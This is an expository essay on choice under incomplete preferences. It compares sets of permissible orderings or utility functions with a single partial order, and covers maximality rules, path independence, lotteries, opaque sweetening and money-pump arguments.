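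### Ties and gaps in the permissible orderings

When orderings can contain ties, the set can permit a choice that the single relation forbids. Suppose there are two permissible orderings, and one ranks x above y while the other ties them. Then x is optimal and y is not, but someone who is permissibly indifferent between them seems free to choose y. Rabinowicz credits this point to Gert and concludes that an option can be worth choosing without being optimal, even when an optimal one is available. On his account, y is weakly optimal, and it is also maximal because x is not better than y. But if we intersect the relation "at least as good as" across the orderings, x counts as better than y, so y is weakly optimal without being maximal.

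Gaps in the permissible orderings cause a different problem. Suppose someone has to pick Mozart, Michelangelo or courage as the theme of a speech praising something admirable. The two permissible orderings rank the artists in opposite ways, and neither ranks courage against either artist. Neither ordering ranks any of the three at least as high as both of the others, so no choice is weakly optimal.

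Rabinowicz therefore proposes a further rule, strong maximality. An option is strongly maximal if at least one permissible ordering ranks nothing on the menu above it. Courage passes this test in both orderings, Mozart in one and Michelangelo in the other. Every finite menu has at least one strongly maximal option. Strong maximality is the same as weak optimality if all the permissible orderings are total, and the same as maximality if the partial order is the only permissible ordering.

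### Options that never come first

In Rabinowicz's example with six items, z is maximal but does not come first in any of the three permissible orderings. The first ranks x+ above z, the second ranks y+ above z, and the third ranks x+, y+ and u above z. z would be a permissible choice against x+ alone, because the second ordering ranks it above x+, and against y+ alone, because the first ranks it above y+, but no permissible ordering ranks it above both.

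The argument for allowing someone to choose z is that no alternative is better. A critic can't name an item she should have taken instead, because it is permissible to prefer z to any one of the alternatives. Chang's rule of choice, as Rabinowicz formulates it, also permits z, because it requires only that an option be comparable with every alternative and worse than none.

Rabinowicz wonders whether such a choice could be justified. His doubt is easiest to understand in K, where y never comes first. If only x and y are available, someone may choose y, because the ordering zyx places y above x. But that ordering also places z above y, so it supports choosing z when z is available. The only ordering that places y above z is xyz, which places x first. Suppose x is a well-paid job, z is a job with plenty of free time, and y is a poor compromise between them. If someone prefers y to x because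 they care about free time, they should like z even more.

This argument assumes that she chooses on the basis of a complete ranking. If she may also leave all three jobs unranked, the ordering with no comparisons is permissible. Nothing is above y in that ordering, so y is strongly maximal. In general, strong maximality permits every maximal option whenever the partial order is one of the permissible orderings. Whether y is choiceworthy therefore depends on whether she may remain undecided about everything that her values leave open. Even if she may, it is odd to defend choosing y by pointing to her indecision, because every permissible complete ranking places another job above y.

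The strength of the case against y also depends on what the orderings represent. If they are sharpenings of a vague "better", then on every sharpening something on the menu is better than y, although it is indeterminate which option that is. So y is definitely not the best option. If the orderings belong to different people, the case is weaker, because everybody's second choice may be a sensible compromise.

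### What each representation can produce

De Bock (2020), in *Choice functions based on sets of strict partial orders*, works out exactly which patterns of choice each representation can produce. A pattern of choice specifies the permissible options on every menu. De Bock's options form a vector space, so one can add them and multiply them by numbers. For example, an option might be a change to someone's stock of fruit, such as two more apples and one fewer orange. The orders have to respect these operations, so if u is better than v, then u + w is better than v + w, and twice u is better than twice v.

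Given a set of partial orders, De Bock counts an option as permissible if at least one of the orders ranks nothing on the menu above it, which is strong maximality. He proves that a pattern of choice comes from some set of this kind exactly when it meets four conditions:

1. If only one option is available, it is permissible.
2. Adding the same thing to every option on the menu makes no difference to which are permissible.
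3. An option that is permissible on a large menu is still permissible on any smaller menu that contains it.
4. Reasons for rejecting the status quo combine. In the simplest case, suppose that at least one of u and u′ is an improvement on the status quo, and so is at least one of v and v′, though it may be open which. Then at least one of u + v, u + v′, u′ + v and u′ + v′ is an improvement too.

Choices based on a single partial order must satisfy one more condition, which De Bock calls being binary. The condition is that an option is permissible on a menu exactly when it is permissible against each of the other options separately. Choices from two-option menus then determine all other choices. They also determine the order, because v is better than u exactly when u is impermissible on a menu of the two. Under K, y is permissible against x and against z separately but not against both together.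 The choices that K permits are therefore not binary, and no partial order of the three options can produce them.

The theorem also covers sets of total orders, but they must meet an extra condition. Suppose someone can swap an apple for an orange, make the reverse swap, or keep her fruit as it is. Every total order that respects addition ranks one of the swaps above keeping the fruit, so keeping it is never weakly optimal, whichever total orders are in the set. But if a partial order ranks neither swap above or below keeping the fruit, keeping it is maximal.

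This seems to favour the partial order, since people who are unsure about a trade often decline it in both directions. But the result depends on De Bock's assumption about addition, which implies that if a swap is an improvement once, it is an improvement every time, however few apples remain. Without the assumption, a total order can rank a balanced stock of fruit above the result of either swap.

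For finitely many options with no such structure, such as flats or trips, there is an older result, the Aizerman–Malishevski theorem. Write C(A) for the permissible options on menu A, and A ∪ B for the menu that combines A and B. A pattern of choice is path independent if, for all menus A and B,

C(A ∪ B) = C(C(A) ∪ B).

If a flat-hunter's choices are path independent, she can make a shortlist from the first batch of flats, add the second batch, and choose from the result, and her permissible choices will be the same as if she had seen all the flats at once. According to Danilov and Koshevoy's *Mathematics of Plott choice functions*, the economist Charles Plott introduced path independence as a weaker alternative to the usual requirements of rationality.

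According to the theorem, a pattern of choice that permits at least one option on every menu is path independent exactly when there is a finite set of total orders such that the permissible options on each menu are those that come first in at least one order. Alva and Doğan (2021), in *Choice and Market Design*, prove this for cases such as a school that admits several applicants from a pool, but the mathematics is the same if we read the selected applicants as the permissible options.

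One direction of the theorem is easy to prove. The shortlist contains each order's first choice from A, so each order's first choice from the shortlist and B together is the same as its first choice from A ∪ B.

For the other direction, Alva and Doğan build the total orders from the pattern of choice. At each step, any option that is permissible on the menu of remaining options can take the next place on the list. This is the top-down procedure for linear extensions, with "permissible" in place of "maximal". The set of all the lists that one can make in this way produces the original choices. (In a worked example with the same pattern as K, they list three orders where the construction gives four. Without the missing one, an option that should be permissible on a two-option menu never comes first there.)

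Path independence is equivalent to two simpler conditions together, which *Choice functions on posets* (Danilov, 2021) calls heredity and outcast. Heredity is the third condition on De Bock's list. Outcast requires that removing impermissible options from a menu not change which of the remaining options are permissible. *Properties of Path-Independent Choice Correspondences and Their Applications* (2025) credits the equivalence to a 1981 paper by Aizerman and Malishevski.

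*The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025) reports that adding one more condition, property γ, gives exactly the patterns that come from a single transitive relation. Property γ requires an option that is permissible on each of two menus to be permissible on the combined menu. For finitely many options, the two representations therefore differ only in whether property γ must hold. K violates it because y is permissible on {x, y} and on {y, z}, but not on {x, y, z}.

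A single partial order can reproduce the choices from K if it ranks several copies of each option. Each option has one copy for each order in K. The partial order ranks the three copies for a given order as that order ranks the options, and leaves all other pairs of copies unranked. An option is permissible if at least one of its available copies is maximal. Danilov and Koshevoy prove that any path-independent pattern of choice can be reproduced by some partial order on copies. But the partial order in this example is only the set K in a different notation, so the result does not show that a partial order of the original options is enough.

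### How much of the set choices reveal

Permissible choices contain more information than the partial order but much less than the set. There are 39 sets of total orders of three options whose intersection contains no comparisons. In each of them, both options are permissible on every two-option menu, so the only possible difference is in what is permissible when all three are available. That leaves four patterns:

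| Permissible when all three are available | Number of sets | Same as choosing a maximal option? |
|---|---|---|
| x, y and z | 27 | yes |
| x and y only | 4 | no |
| x and z only | 4 | no |
| y and z only | 4 | no |

At least two options must each come first in some order in the set, because an option that came first in every order would be better than the others. Each option comes first in two of the six possible orders. If all three options come first in some order in the set, the set contains one or both of the two orders for each option. That leaves three possibilities for each option, so there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such sets.

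If y never comes first, the set contains only orders from xyz, xzy, zxy and zyx. It must include xyz, the only one of these with y above z, and zyx, the only one with y above x. The other two are optional, so there are four such sets, one of which is K. The same reasoning applies if x or z never comes first.

In each of the remaining 24 sets of total orders of three options, at least one pair of options is ranked, so the set permits the same choices as its partial order. These sets have 18 different partial orders. The 63 sets together produce 22 patterns of choice and 19 partial orders. For three options, then, we learn only slightly more about a set from all its permissible choices than from its partial order.

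Danilov and Koshevoy identify which sets of orders can be told apart by the choices they permit. They define a notion of convexity for sets of orders and show that each path-independent pattern of choice corresponds to exactly one convex set. For K, the convex set contains the three original orders and zxy. Adding zxy does not change which choices are permissible, because z already comes first in zyx, and on every two-option menu each option already comes first in some order in K. So someone who observes only which choices are permissible cannot tell whether zxy is a permissible ordering.

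For the flats, the corresponding convex set contains all four linear extensions. Permitting only abcd and badc therefore doesn't change what the flat-hunter may choose from any one menu. The restriction shows only when we consider two choices together. For example, neither ordering supports choosing both a over b and d over c.

### Counting the permissible options

On large menus, the two rules can differ a great deal. Suppose there are 1,000 options and three permissible total orders, each drawn independently at random. At most three options are weakly optimal, because each order has only one first choice, but about 29 are maximal on average.

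We can derive this figure by starting with two random orders:

1. List i options from best to worst according to the first order. The option in place j is maximal exactly when the second order ranks it above all j − 1 options higher on the list. Options lower on the list cannot be better than it, whatever the second order.
2. The second order is equally likely to place any of the first j options highest, so the probability that the option in place j is maximal is 1/j. The average number of maximal options is therefore H(i) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i, and by symmetry each of the i options has probability H(i)/i of being maximal.
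3. Now take n options and three orders, and list the options according to the first order. The option in place i is maximal exactly when none of the options higher on the list beats it in both of the other orders. By step 2, the probability of this is H(i)/i.
4. Adding up these probabilities for i = 1 to n gives

   H(1)/1 + H(2)/2 + … + H(n)/n = ½ [H(n)² + (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)].

For n = 1,000, H(n) is about 7.485 and the sum of inverse squares is about 1.644, so the average is about 28.8.

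The same reasoning works for any number of orders. Baryshnikov (2008), in *On expected number of maximal points in polytopes*, credits the general formula to Barndorff-Nielsen and Sobel (1966), though the printed version has a stray factor of 1/n. For 1,000 options it gives:

| Independent random orders | Maximal options, on average | Weakly optimal options, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 | 2 |
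| 3 | 28.8 | 3 |
| 4 | 76.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 157 | 5 |

With enough orders, maximality rules out almost nothing. The probability that one option beats another in all of 20 orders is 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. There are 999,000 ways to pick a first and a second option from 1,000, so on average fewer than one option fails to be maximal. At most 20 options are weakly optimal. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that for large menus the change is abrupt and happens when the number of orders is about 2.885 times the natural logarithm of the number of options, or about 20 for 1,000 options.

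Real rankings are seldom independent, and the more they conflict, the more options are maximal. Baryshnikov shows how large this effect is when options are points scattered evenly over a region. Suppose each option has two scores. If the region is a square with one side for each score, the scores are independent and the number of maximal options grows like the logarithm of the number of options. If the best available options lie along a sloping edge, where more of one score means less of the other, the number of maximal options grows like the square root. A hundred times as many options then yield about ten times as many maximal ones, although at most two options are first on one score or the other.

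The comparison also assumes that the three orders are the only permissible ones. If they are, a chooser who has only the partial order may pick any of about 26 options that none of the three orders ranks first. If the three orders are only a compact way to encode the partial order, those choices need not be mistakes.

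## What changes when the outcomes are uncertain?

Most choices are between lotteries, options that can lead to several outcomes, each with some probability. A ranking of the outcomes is not enough to rank the lotteries. Suppose two people rank the flats a > b > c > d, and each can have either b for certain or a coin toss between a and d. If one thinks b is nearly as good as a, and the other thinks b is barely better than d, the first will probably take b and the second may prefer the coin toss.

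The usual remedy is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. We compare lotteries by expected utility, the average of those numbers weighted by probability. If the flats have utilities 10, 9, 1 and 0, b has expected utility 9 and the coin toss has 5. If b's utility is 2 instead, the coin toss still has expected utility 5 and now ranks above b. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, but the relative sizes of the differences matter.

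Under risk, a set of total orders has to become a set of utility functions, each a permissible way to evaluate lotteries as well as outcomes. The single partial order has to become a relation between lotteries.

### The unanimity theorem

In the standard theory, four axioms give a single utility function: completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, showed what remains when we drop completeness. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi’s aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, state the result for finitely many outcomes, and also credit it to Shapley and Baucells (1998). The relation "at least as good as" between lotteries has to satisfy four conditions:

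- **Reflexivity:** every lottery is at least as good as itself.
- **Transitivity:** this is the same condition as for outcomes.
- **Independence:** p is at least as good as q exactly when a mixture of p with any third lottery is at least as good as the same mixture of q with that lottery.
- **Continuity:** comparisons survive in the limit, a slightly stronger condition than the usual one.

These conditions hold exactly when there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

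p is at least as good as q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U.

The proof uses the fact that, given independence, the comparison between p and q depends only on p − q, the amount of probability each outcome gains or loses. The shifts of probability that count as improvements form a closed convex cone, so adding them, scaling them up or down, or taking limits gives further improvements. For any shift outside the cone, there is a utility function whose expected value is lowered by that shift but not by any shift in the cone. U can be the set of all utility functions whose expected value is not lowered by any shift in the cone.

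The set U is not unique. Two sets of utility functions give the same comparisons exactly when they generate the same closed convex cone after we add all constant functions to each. We can therefore add to U any positive multiples, shifted copies, averages or limits of its functions without changing any comparison.

A relation between lotteries can therefore contain information that a partial order of outcomes lacks. The rankings abcd and badc give the same partial order of the flats as abdc and bacd. Suppose the utilities are:

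| Function | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u (abcd) | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| u′ (badc) | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| v (abdc) | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| v′ (bacd) | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

A coin toss between a and d and a coin toss between b and c are both worth 1.5 on u and on u′, so they are equally good. On v the first toss is worth 2 and the second 1, and on v′ the values are reversed, so there is a gap between them. The flat-hunter's partial order of the flats is the same in both cases, but her comparisons of lotteries distinguish the two pairs of functions.

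### When strict preferences survive

Under Dubra and colleagues' formula, p is better than q if at least one function in U ranks p higher and none ranks q higher, even if some functions tie them. Choosing by a single function from U is therefore risky, because a function that ties p and q allows the choice of q even though p is better.

Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, works out when we can avoid this. He looks for a compact set of functions (for finitely many outcomes, one that is closed and bounded) that meets two conditions:

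- p is better than q if and only if every function gives p a higher expected utility.
- p and q are equally good if and only if every function gives them the same expected utility.

Such a set exists if "better than" satisfies independence and survives small changes, meaning that if p is better than q, every lottery close enough to p is better than q, and p is better than every lottery close enough to q. Ties must satisfy independence too, and a lottery must tie with q if some lotteries arbitrarily close to it are better than q and others are worse. Once we fix the zero point and the unit, the set is unique up to its closed convex hull.

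The two theorems cover different preferences. Evren shows that preferences can fit both only if they are complete or rank no lottery above another. He acknowledges that his version has a drawback. If 99 functions rank p above q and the hundredth ties them, p is not better than q. The same disagreement about ties arose for weak orders, and Rabinowicz's account of permissible preferences again supports the stricter rule, which here is Evren's.

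### Averages and compromises

The convex hull of a set of utility functions contains the functions themselves and all their weighted averages. If u₁ and u₂ both give lottery p at least as much expected utility as lottery q, then so does every weighted average of u₁ and u₂, because expected utility is linear. Adding the averages to the set therefore never changes a comparison between two lotteries. But an average can rank outcomes in an order that no function in the original set produces.

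Suppose someone is choosing between three jobs. A is well paid but leaves no free time, B leaves plenty of free time but pays badly, and C is a compromise. One permissible utility function reflects only pay and the other only free time:

| Function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 1 | 0 | c |
| u₂ | 0 | 1 | c |

For any c between 0 and 1, the two rankings are A > C > B and B > C > A. We can therefore tell whether C is a good or poor compromise from the utilities, but not from the rankings alone.

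If c = 0.4, C is maximal among the three jobs, since neither A nor B is better than C on both functions. But a fair coin toss between A and B is worth 0.5 on both, so the coin toss is better than C.

If c = 0.6, no lottery over the jobs is better than C on both u₁ and u₂. A lottery that gives A with probability w and B otherwise is worth w on u₁ and 1 − w on u₂, and these cannot both be 0.6 or more. Adding a chance of C doesn't change this. The average of u₁ and u₂ gives A and B 0.5 each and C 0.6, so it ranks C first, even though u₁ ranks A first and u₂ ranks B first.

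| Is C permissible if it has to be … | c = 0.4 | c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| maximal among the three jobs? | yes | yes |
| maximal when lotteries over the jobs are available too? | no | yes |
| first on some weighted average of u₁ and u₂? | no | yes |
| first on u₁ or u₂ itself? | no | no |

The second and third rows agree because, as Evren proves, whenever a menu includes every mixture of its options, the maximal options are exactly those that rank first under some weighted average.

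There is a good case for permitting C when c = 0.6. If someone may care only about pay or only about free time, it would be odd if she couldn't care about both. And if she may take either A or B, she may presumably toss a coin to decide between them. That lottery is worth 0.5 on both functions, so forbidding C would steer her towards something worse than C on every permissible function. The argument doesn't require a common scale for pay and free time. If we multiply u₁ by ten, equal weights no longer put C first, but other weights do.

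The argument for including averages is weaker if there are independent reasons to exclude the middle position. One possible case is Braddon-Mitchell's philosopher, who may favour either the analytic or the continental tradition but may not be indifferent between them. Another is a couple who have agreed that one of them will decide, since neither partner's utility function then supports C.

When c = 0.4, it is hard to see why the job-hunter should prefer a coin toss between A and B to C, since she prefers neither A nor B to C. In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman (2023) calls the principle behind this difficulty Negative Dominance: you should prefer one lottery to another only if you prefer some prize in the first to some prize in the second. He imagines Mira, who loves both marbles and matchsticks. She has a gap between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks,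 and another between keeping what she has and trading two matchsticks for four marbles. Should she accept a coin toss between the two trades?

Mira is neutral about risk when only one of the goods is at stake, so a coin toss that wins or loses four marbles is exactly as good to her as no toss. Writing each prize as (matchsticks, marbles), Lederman argues as follows:

1. An even chance of (4, 0) or (−4, 0) is as good to her as what she has. So is an even chance of (0, 4) or (0, −4).
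2. By independence, a lottery with equal chances of all four prizes is also as good as what she has.
3. Now add four marbles to (−4, 0) and four matchsticks to (0, −4). The prizes are (4, 0), (−4, 4), (0, 4) and (4, −4), and the lottery is better than what she has.
4. An even chance of (−4, 4) or (0, 4) is as good as (−2, 4), since only matchsticks vary. An even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) is as good as (4, −2).
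5. By independence, the improved lottery is as good as a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2), which are the two trades. So she should prefer the coin toss to what she has.

Anyone who keeps Negative Dominance therefore has to give up independence or deny that Mira can be neutral about risk in this way. Giving up independence means giving up sets of utility functions, since the unanimity formula implies independence. Lederman develops a theory without independence but isn't sure that it's correct either.

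In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) reject Negative Dominance. Their example compares a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday to a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss gives an average of $150,000 and 30 days. Someone who values both money and holidays linearly would presumably prefer the certain package to the coin toss, because it offers more of both than the coin toss does on average. She may still not prefer it to either of the coin toss's possible outcomes. Similarly, when c = 0.6, C is better than the coin toss but not better than A or B. The same explanation works in reverse when c = 0.4.

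### Choices that reveal the whole set

Including the averages changes what someone may choose, even though it changes no pairwise comparison. Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2010), in *Coherent choice functions under uncertainty*, prove a general result of this kind for sets of probability distributions, with utilities held fixed. They call an option permissible if it has the highest expected utility under at least one distribution in the set. They show that any two different sets, whatever their shapes, permit different choices from at least one menu.

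The job example has the same mathematics if we replace u₁ and u₂ with two possible states of the world, and the weights on them with probabilities. Seidenfeld and colleagues use a version of it with c = 0.4 and compare three rules, for a set in which each state's probability lies between 0.25 and 0.75:

- Maximality permits all three options.
- Their own rule permits A and B, because no probability puts C first.
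- A cautious rule that maximises the lowest expected utility permits only C, which is worth 0.4 for certain, while A and B could each be worth as little as 0.25.

The proof of the general result uses a menu that tests whether the set includes one particular distribution. For equal probabilities, the menu is A, B and C with c = 0.5. If the two states are equally likely, all three options are worth 0.5. On any other distribution, A or B is worth more than C. So C is permissible exactly when the set includes equal probabilities. For a probability of 0.25 for the first state, the menu contains an option worth 1 in that state and 0 in the other, an option worth 0 in the first state and 1/3 in the other, and an option worth 0.25 in both.

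We can learn far more about the set behind the choices from menus of this kind than from menus of flats or trips. But the test relies on exact ties, and each distribution needs its own menu. If C is worth 0.501 instead of 0.5, it is permissible for a range of probabilities.

If we can tell from permissible choices whether averages belong in the set, we need a reason to include them or leave them out. The philosopher Isaac Levi requires the set to be convex, meaning it must include all weighted averages of its members. The usual defence is that someone torn between two evaluations shouldn't rule out a compromise in advance, and that weighted averages preserve every comparison on which the two evaluations agree.

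Seidenfeld and colleagues reply that averages can destroy other kinds of agreement. Two medical experts disagree about whether a patient has an allergy and about whether it will be sunny, but both regard the weather as irrelevant to the allergy:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of an allergy | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Probability of sun | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability of an allergy if it is sunny | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
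| Value of treatment 1 (for patients without the allergy) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Value of treatment 2 (for patients with the allergy) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Value of paying 0.01 to let the weather decide | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Under the average distribution, sunshine is evidence of an allergy, so the best plan is to pay a small fee for a weather report and choose the treatment accordingly. Neither expert would choose this plan, and both could explain what is wrong with it. Formally, it is a compromise like job C. If we rescale the values so that each expert's preferred treatment is worth 1 and the other 0, the plan is worth 0.75 to both, which corresponds to c = 0.75. Anyone who defends convexity by appealing only to these numbers must therefore accept the plan. Seidenfeld and colleagues note that the example depends on choosing a whole plan in advance. If the doctor decides step by step,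 the rules they favour forbid paying for the weather report, whether or not the set is convex.

Averaging utility functions can also break a link between preferences. Suppose the flat-hunter permits only the rankings abcd and badc, so that anyone who favours quiet among the good flats also favours it among the poor ones. One function gives a, b, c and d the utilities 11, 10, 3 and 0, and the other gives them 10, 13, 0 and 1. Their average is 10.5, 11.5, 1.5 and 0.5, which gives the excluded ranking bacd.

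This happens because one function gives quiet more weight in poor flats, while the other gives the centre more weight in good flats. If the link holds because the importance of location does not depend on the flat's condition, each function should have the same difference between a and b as between c and d. The functions u and u′ and all their averages meet this requirement, so none of them ranks a above b without also ranking c above d. Whether convexity is harmless therefore depends on why the flat-hunter excludes the other rankings.

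### Opaque sweetening

Hare (2010), in *Take the sugar*, describes items A, A+, B and B+ like the traveller's four trips, where a $100 bonus improves a trip but doesn't settle the choice between countries. His puzzle of opaque sweetening offers her two lotteries on the same coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain lottery | Australia | South Africa |
| Sweetened lottery | South Africa + $100 | Australia + $100 |

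Every permissible utility function favours the sweetened lottery, because both lotteries give her an even chance of each country and every function ranks each trip with the bonus above the same trip without it. But if she compares the lotteries state by state, she finds a gap in each state. If the coin lands heads, the choice is between Australia and South Africa with a bonus, and if it lands tails, it is between South Africa and Australia with a bonus. So she knows before the toss that she won't prefer the sweetened lottery's outcome to the other lottery's, whichever way the coin lands.

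This is not necessarily a conflict between a set of utility functions and a partial order, because someone who has only the partial order can also reach the first verdict. They can use stochastic dominance, which looks at the probabilities of the outcomes and ignores the states in which they occur. Swapping heads and tails in the sweetened lottery leaves the chance of each trip unchanged, and each trip is then better than the corresponding one in the plain lottery. Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, argues that we should use stochastic dominance even when some outcomes are not comparable.

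The definition needs care when there are gaps. In Francis and Gustafsson's wording, one lottery is preferred to another if, for each possible outcome, it is at least as likely to give something at least as good as that outcome, and for some outcome it is more likely to. Suppose neither apple juice nor orange juice is better than the other, a mixture of the two is better than either, and poison is worse than all three. By this definition, a coin toss between the mixture and poison is preferred to a coin toss between apple juice and orange juice. Both coin tosses give a one-in-two chance of something at least as good as apple juice, and the same chance of something at least as good as orange juice, but only the first can give the mixture.

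We can repair the definition by considering groups of outcomes instead of single outcomes. If a group contains, along with each of its members, every better outcome, then the dominating lottery must be at least as likely as the other to give something in that group. The coin toss with poison then fails, because it gives only a one-in-two chance of juice of any kind. In this form, one lottery dominates another exactly when we can turn the worse lottery into the better one by moving probability from outcomes to better ones. Stochastic dominance on a partial order therefore agrees with unanimity among all utility functions that respect that order.

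A smaller set of functions can rank more lotteries. With three unranked jobs, stochastic dominance never ranks one lottery above another. But u₁ and u₂, for example, both rank the coin toss between A and B above C when c = 0.4 and below C when c = 0.6. The partial order of the jobs contains neither comparison, though it is enough to settle the traveller's case.

A set of utility functions can also produce the opposite verdict. Lederman describes a rule that Hare considered and rejected, which allows a different permissible function in each state. The traveller could use a function that strongly favours Australia if the coin lands heads and one that strongly favours South Africa if it lands tails, and the plain lottery would then come out ahead. So both verdicts are available on both representations:

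| Representation | The sweetened lottery is required | Either lottery is permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Set of utility functions | use one function for all states | allow a different function in each state |
| Partial order of outcomes | use stochastic dominance | compare the outcomes state by state |

The dispute is therefore about how to extend values from outcomes to lotteries. Francis and Gustafsson discuss an argument for comparing lotteries state by state. If the traveller knows that she wouldn't prefer the sweetened lottery once she had full information, she may defer to her better-informed self now. But deferring doesn't always make sense. Suppose one ticket gives a trip with a bonus on heads and the plain trip on tails, and another does the reverse. She knows that with full information she would prefer one of the tickets, yet before the toss she should be indifferent.

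State-by-state comparison also goes wrong when each lottery involves only one kind of good. In Lederman's example, Mira can choose a coin toss that loses four matchsticks on heads and wins four on tails, or one that loses two marbles on heads and wins four on tails. The first has an average gain of zero and the second an average gain of one marble, so she should prefer the second. But there is plausibly a gap between the two results in each state, so state-by-state comparison would permit her to choose the first. The rule that allows a different utility function in each state is even more permissive, since it would let her refuse a coin toss that wins a hundred matchsticks on heads and loses one on tails.

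Francis and Gustafsson also give a direct argument for the sweetened lottery. They begin with outcomes that are easy to compare, such as an apple and poison. It shouldn't matter whether we get the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the reverse, and the same is true of an orange and poison. Now take three equally likely states:

| Lottery | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | apple | orange | poison |
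| G₂ | poison | orange | apple |
| G₃ | orange | poison | apple |
| G₄ | orange | apple | poison |

Each lottery differs from the one before only by swapping poison with a fruit. The sure-thing principle lets us ignore the state in which two lotteries give the same result, so we should be indifferent between each lottery and the next. By transitivity, we should be indifferent between G₁ and G₄, which differ only by swapping the apple and the orange. So it shouldn't matter which state gives which fruit, even if neither fruit is better. Likewise, the traveller should be indifferent between the plain lottery and its reverse, South Africa on heads and Australia on tails. The sweetened lottery adds $100 to the reversed lottery however the coin lands, so it is better than both the reversed lottery and the plain one. To permit the plain lottery, she would have to give up transitivity or the sure-thing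 principle, or care whether the poison comes with heads or with tails.

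## Does either representation expose an agent to losses over a series of choices?

Suppose the traveller has x+, the trip to Australia with the $100 bonus. A dealer offers her South Africa (y) in exchange. If she accepts, he offers her Australia without the bonus (x) for South Africa. Her values have a gap between x+ and y and another between y and x, so neither swap goes against them. But if she makes both, she has given up $100 for nothing.

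Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, calls this one the single-souring money pump, because it needs only one slightly worsened version of an option. In the single-sweetening money pump, the traveller starts with x. The dealer offers her y for x, and he will offer her x+ for y only if she accepts. If she refuses the first swap, she keeps x when she could have had x+.

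The traveller's values permit her to lose in both cases, but they don't force her to. Gustafsson calls such money pumps "non-forcing" and thinks they would be a poor way to exploit anyone. The traveller may stop after the first swap, and the dealer will then have only exchanged one trip for another.

### Four policies

Whether the traveller loses depends on how she chooses between options that her values leave unranked. One policy is to take any maximal option at each step. Both x+ and y are maximal at the dealer's first offer, and both y and x are maximal at his second. If she tosses a coin each time, she has a 1/4 chance of ending up with x.

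She could instead pick one of her three permissible orderings afresh at each step and follow it. She makes the first swap if she picks y > x+ > x, and the second if she then picks x+ > x > y. If she is equally likely to pick each ordering every time, she ends up with x with probability 1/9. So she can lose even though each step follows a complete ranking.

If she picks one ordering and keeps it, she can't end up with anything worse than an option she held earlier, because every swap she makes moves her up that ordering. With y > x+ > x, she makes the first swap and refuses the second, and with either of the other orderings she keeps x+.

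The remaining policy uses memory instead of an ordering. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) suggests that an agent should never choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. When the traveller swaps x+ for y, she turns down x+, so she must then refuse x, because it is worse than x+.

| Policy | Can she swap x+ for y and then y for x? | What must she remember? |
|---|---|---|
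| Any maximal option at each step | yes | nothing |
| A permissible ordering picked afresh at each step | yes | nothing |
| One ordering, picked once and kept | no | the ordering |
| Nothing worse than an option already turned down | no | the best options she has turned down |

The memory rule requires her to remember only a short list of options. If she has turned down both x+ and x, she can forget x, since anything worse than x is also worse than x+. The options she has to remember are all unranked against one another, so their number never exceeds the width of her partial order, which is two for the traveller.

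The memory rule also allows her some choices that a fixed ordering would rule out. She could swap x for y, swap y back for x, and then refuse South Africa with a bonus. Someone who made the same swaps because she found the two plain trips equally good would have to accept that last offer.

Thornley proves that the memory rule never requires her to choose against her preferences, provided that her preferences are transitive, she knows which offers are coming, and she takes her own later choices into account. Suppose she passes up p and then has to choose between q and r. If q is worse than p, the rule requires her to take r. This goes against her preferences only if r is worse than q. But then r is also worse than p, so if she had looked ahead she would have taken p.

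The proof fails if the agent doesn't know what offers are coming. If the dealer cancels the South African trip after the first swap and leaves her a choice between x and something worse than x, the rule permits neither option. Thornley attributes such losses to the agent's ignorance rather than to the gaps in her preferences. Someone who definitely preferred y to x+ would have made the same swap and suffered the same loss.

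The traveller also needs foresight to avoid a loss in the single-sweetening pump. If she always follows x+ > x > y but considers each offer on its own, she refuses to swap x for y and never gets the chance to have x+, so a complete ranking isn't enough to protect her. Thornley's memory rule doesn't help, because she hasn't turned down x+ itself. She needs a matching rule about the future that forbids settling for an option when she could go on to get a better one.

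### Keeping an ordering without the set

Someone who has only a partial order can also pick an ordering and keep it, since every partial order has a linear extension (Szpilrajn's theorem). She can build the ordering one choice at a time. When the traveller swaps x+ for y, she can record that she now ranks y above x+. By transitivity she also ranks y above x, so she refuses the second swap. Any linear extension protects her, whether or not it is permissible.

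An impermissible extension can still lead to a different kind of loss. Suppose the flat-hunter has to rent a flat for each of two years. Only a and b are available in the first year, and only c and d in the second. Her permissible rankings are abcd and badc. The corresponding utility functions give a, b, c and d the values 11, 10, 3 and 0, and 10, 13, 0 and 1. If she adds up the utilities for the two years, the four possible plans have these totals:

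| Plan | Total on the first function | Total on the second function |
|---|---|---|
| a, then c | 14 | 10 |
| b, then d | 10 | 14 |
| a, then d | 11 | 11 |
| b, then c | 13 | 13 |

If she keeps abcd, she rents a and then c, and if she keeps badc, she rents b and then d. No other plan is better than either of these on both functions. But if she has only the partial order of the flats, she may pick the extension abdc and rent a and then d. This plan is worse than b and then c on both functions, even though she has followed a single ranking throughout.

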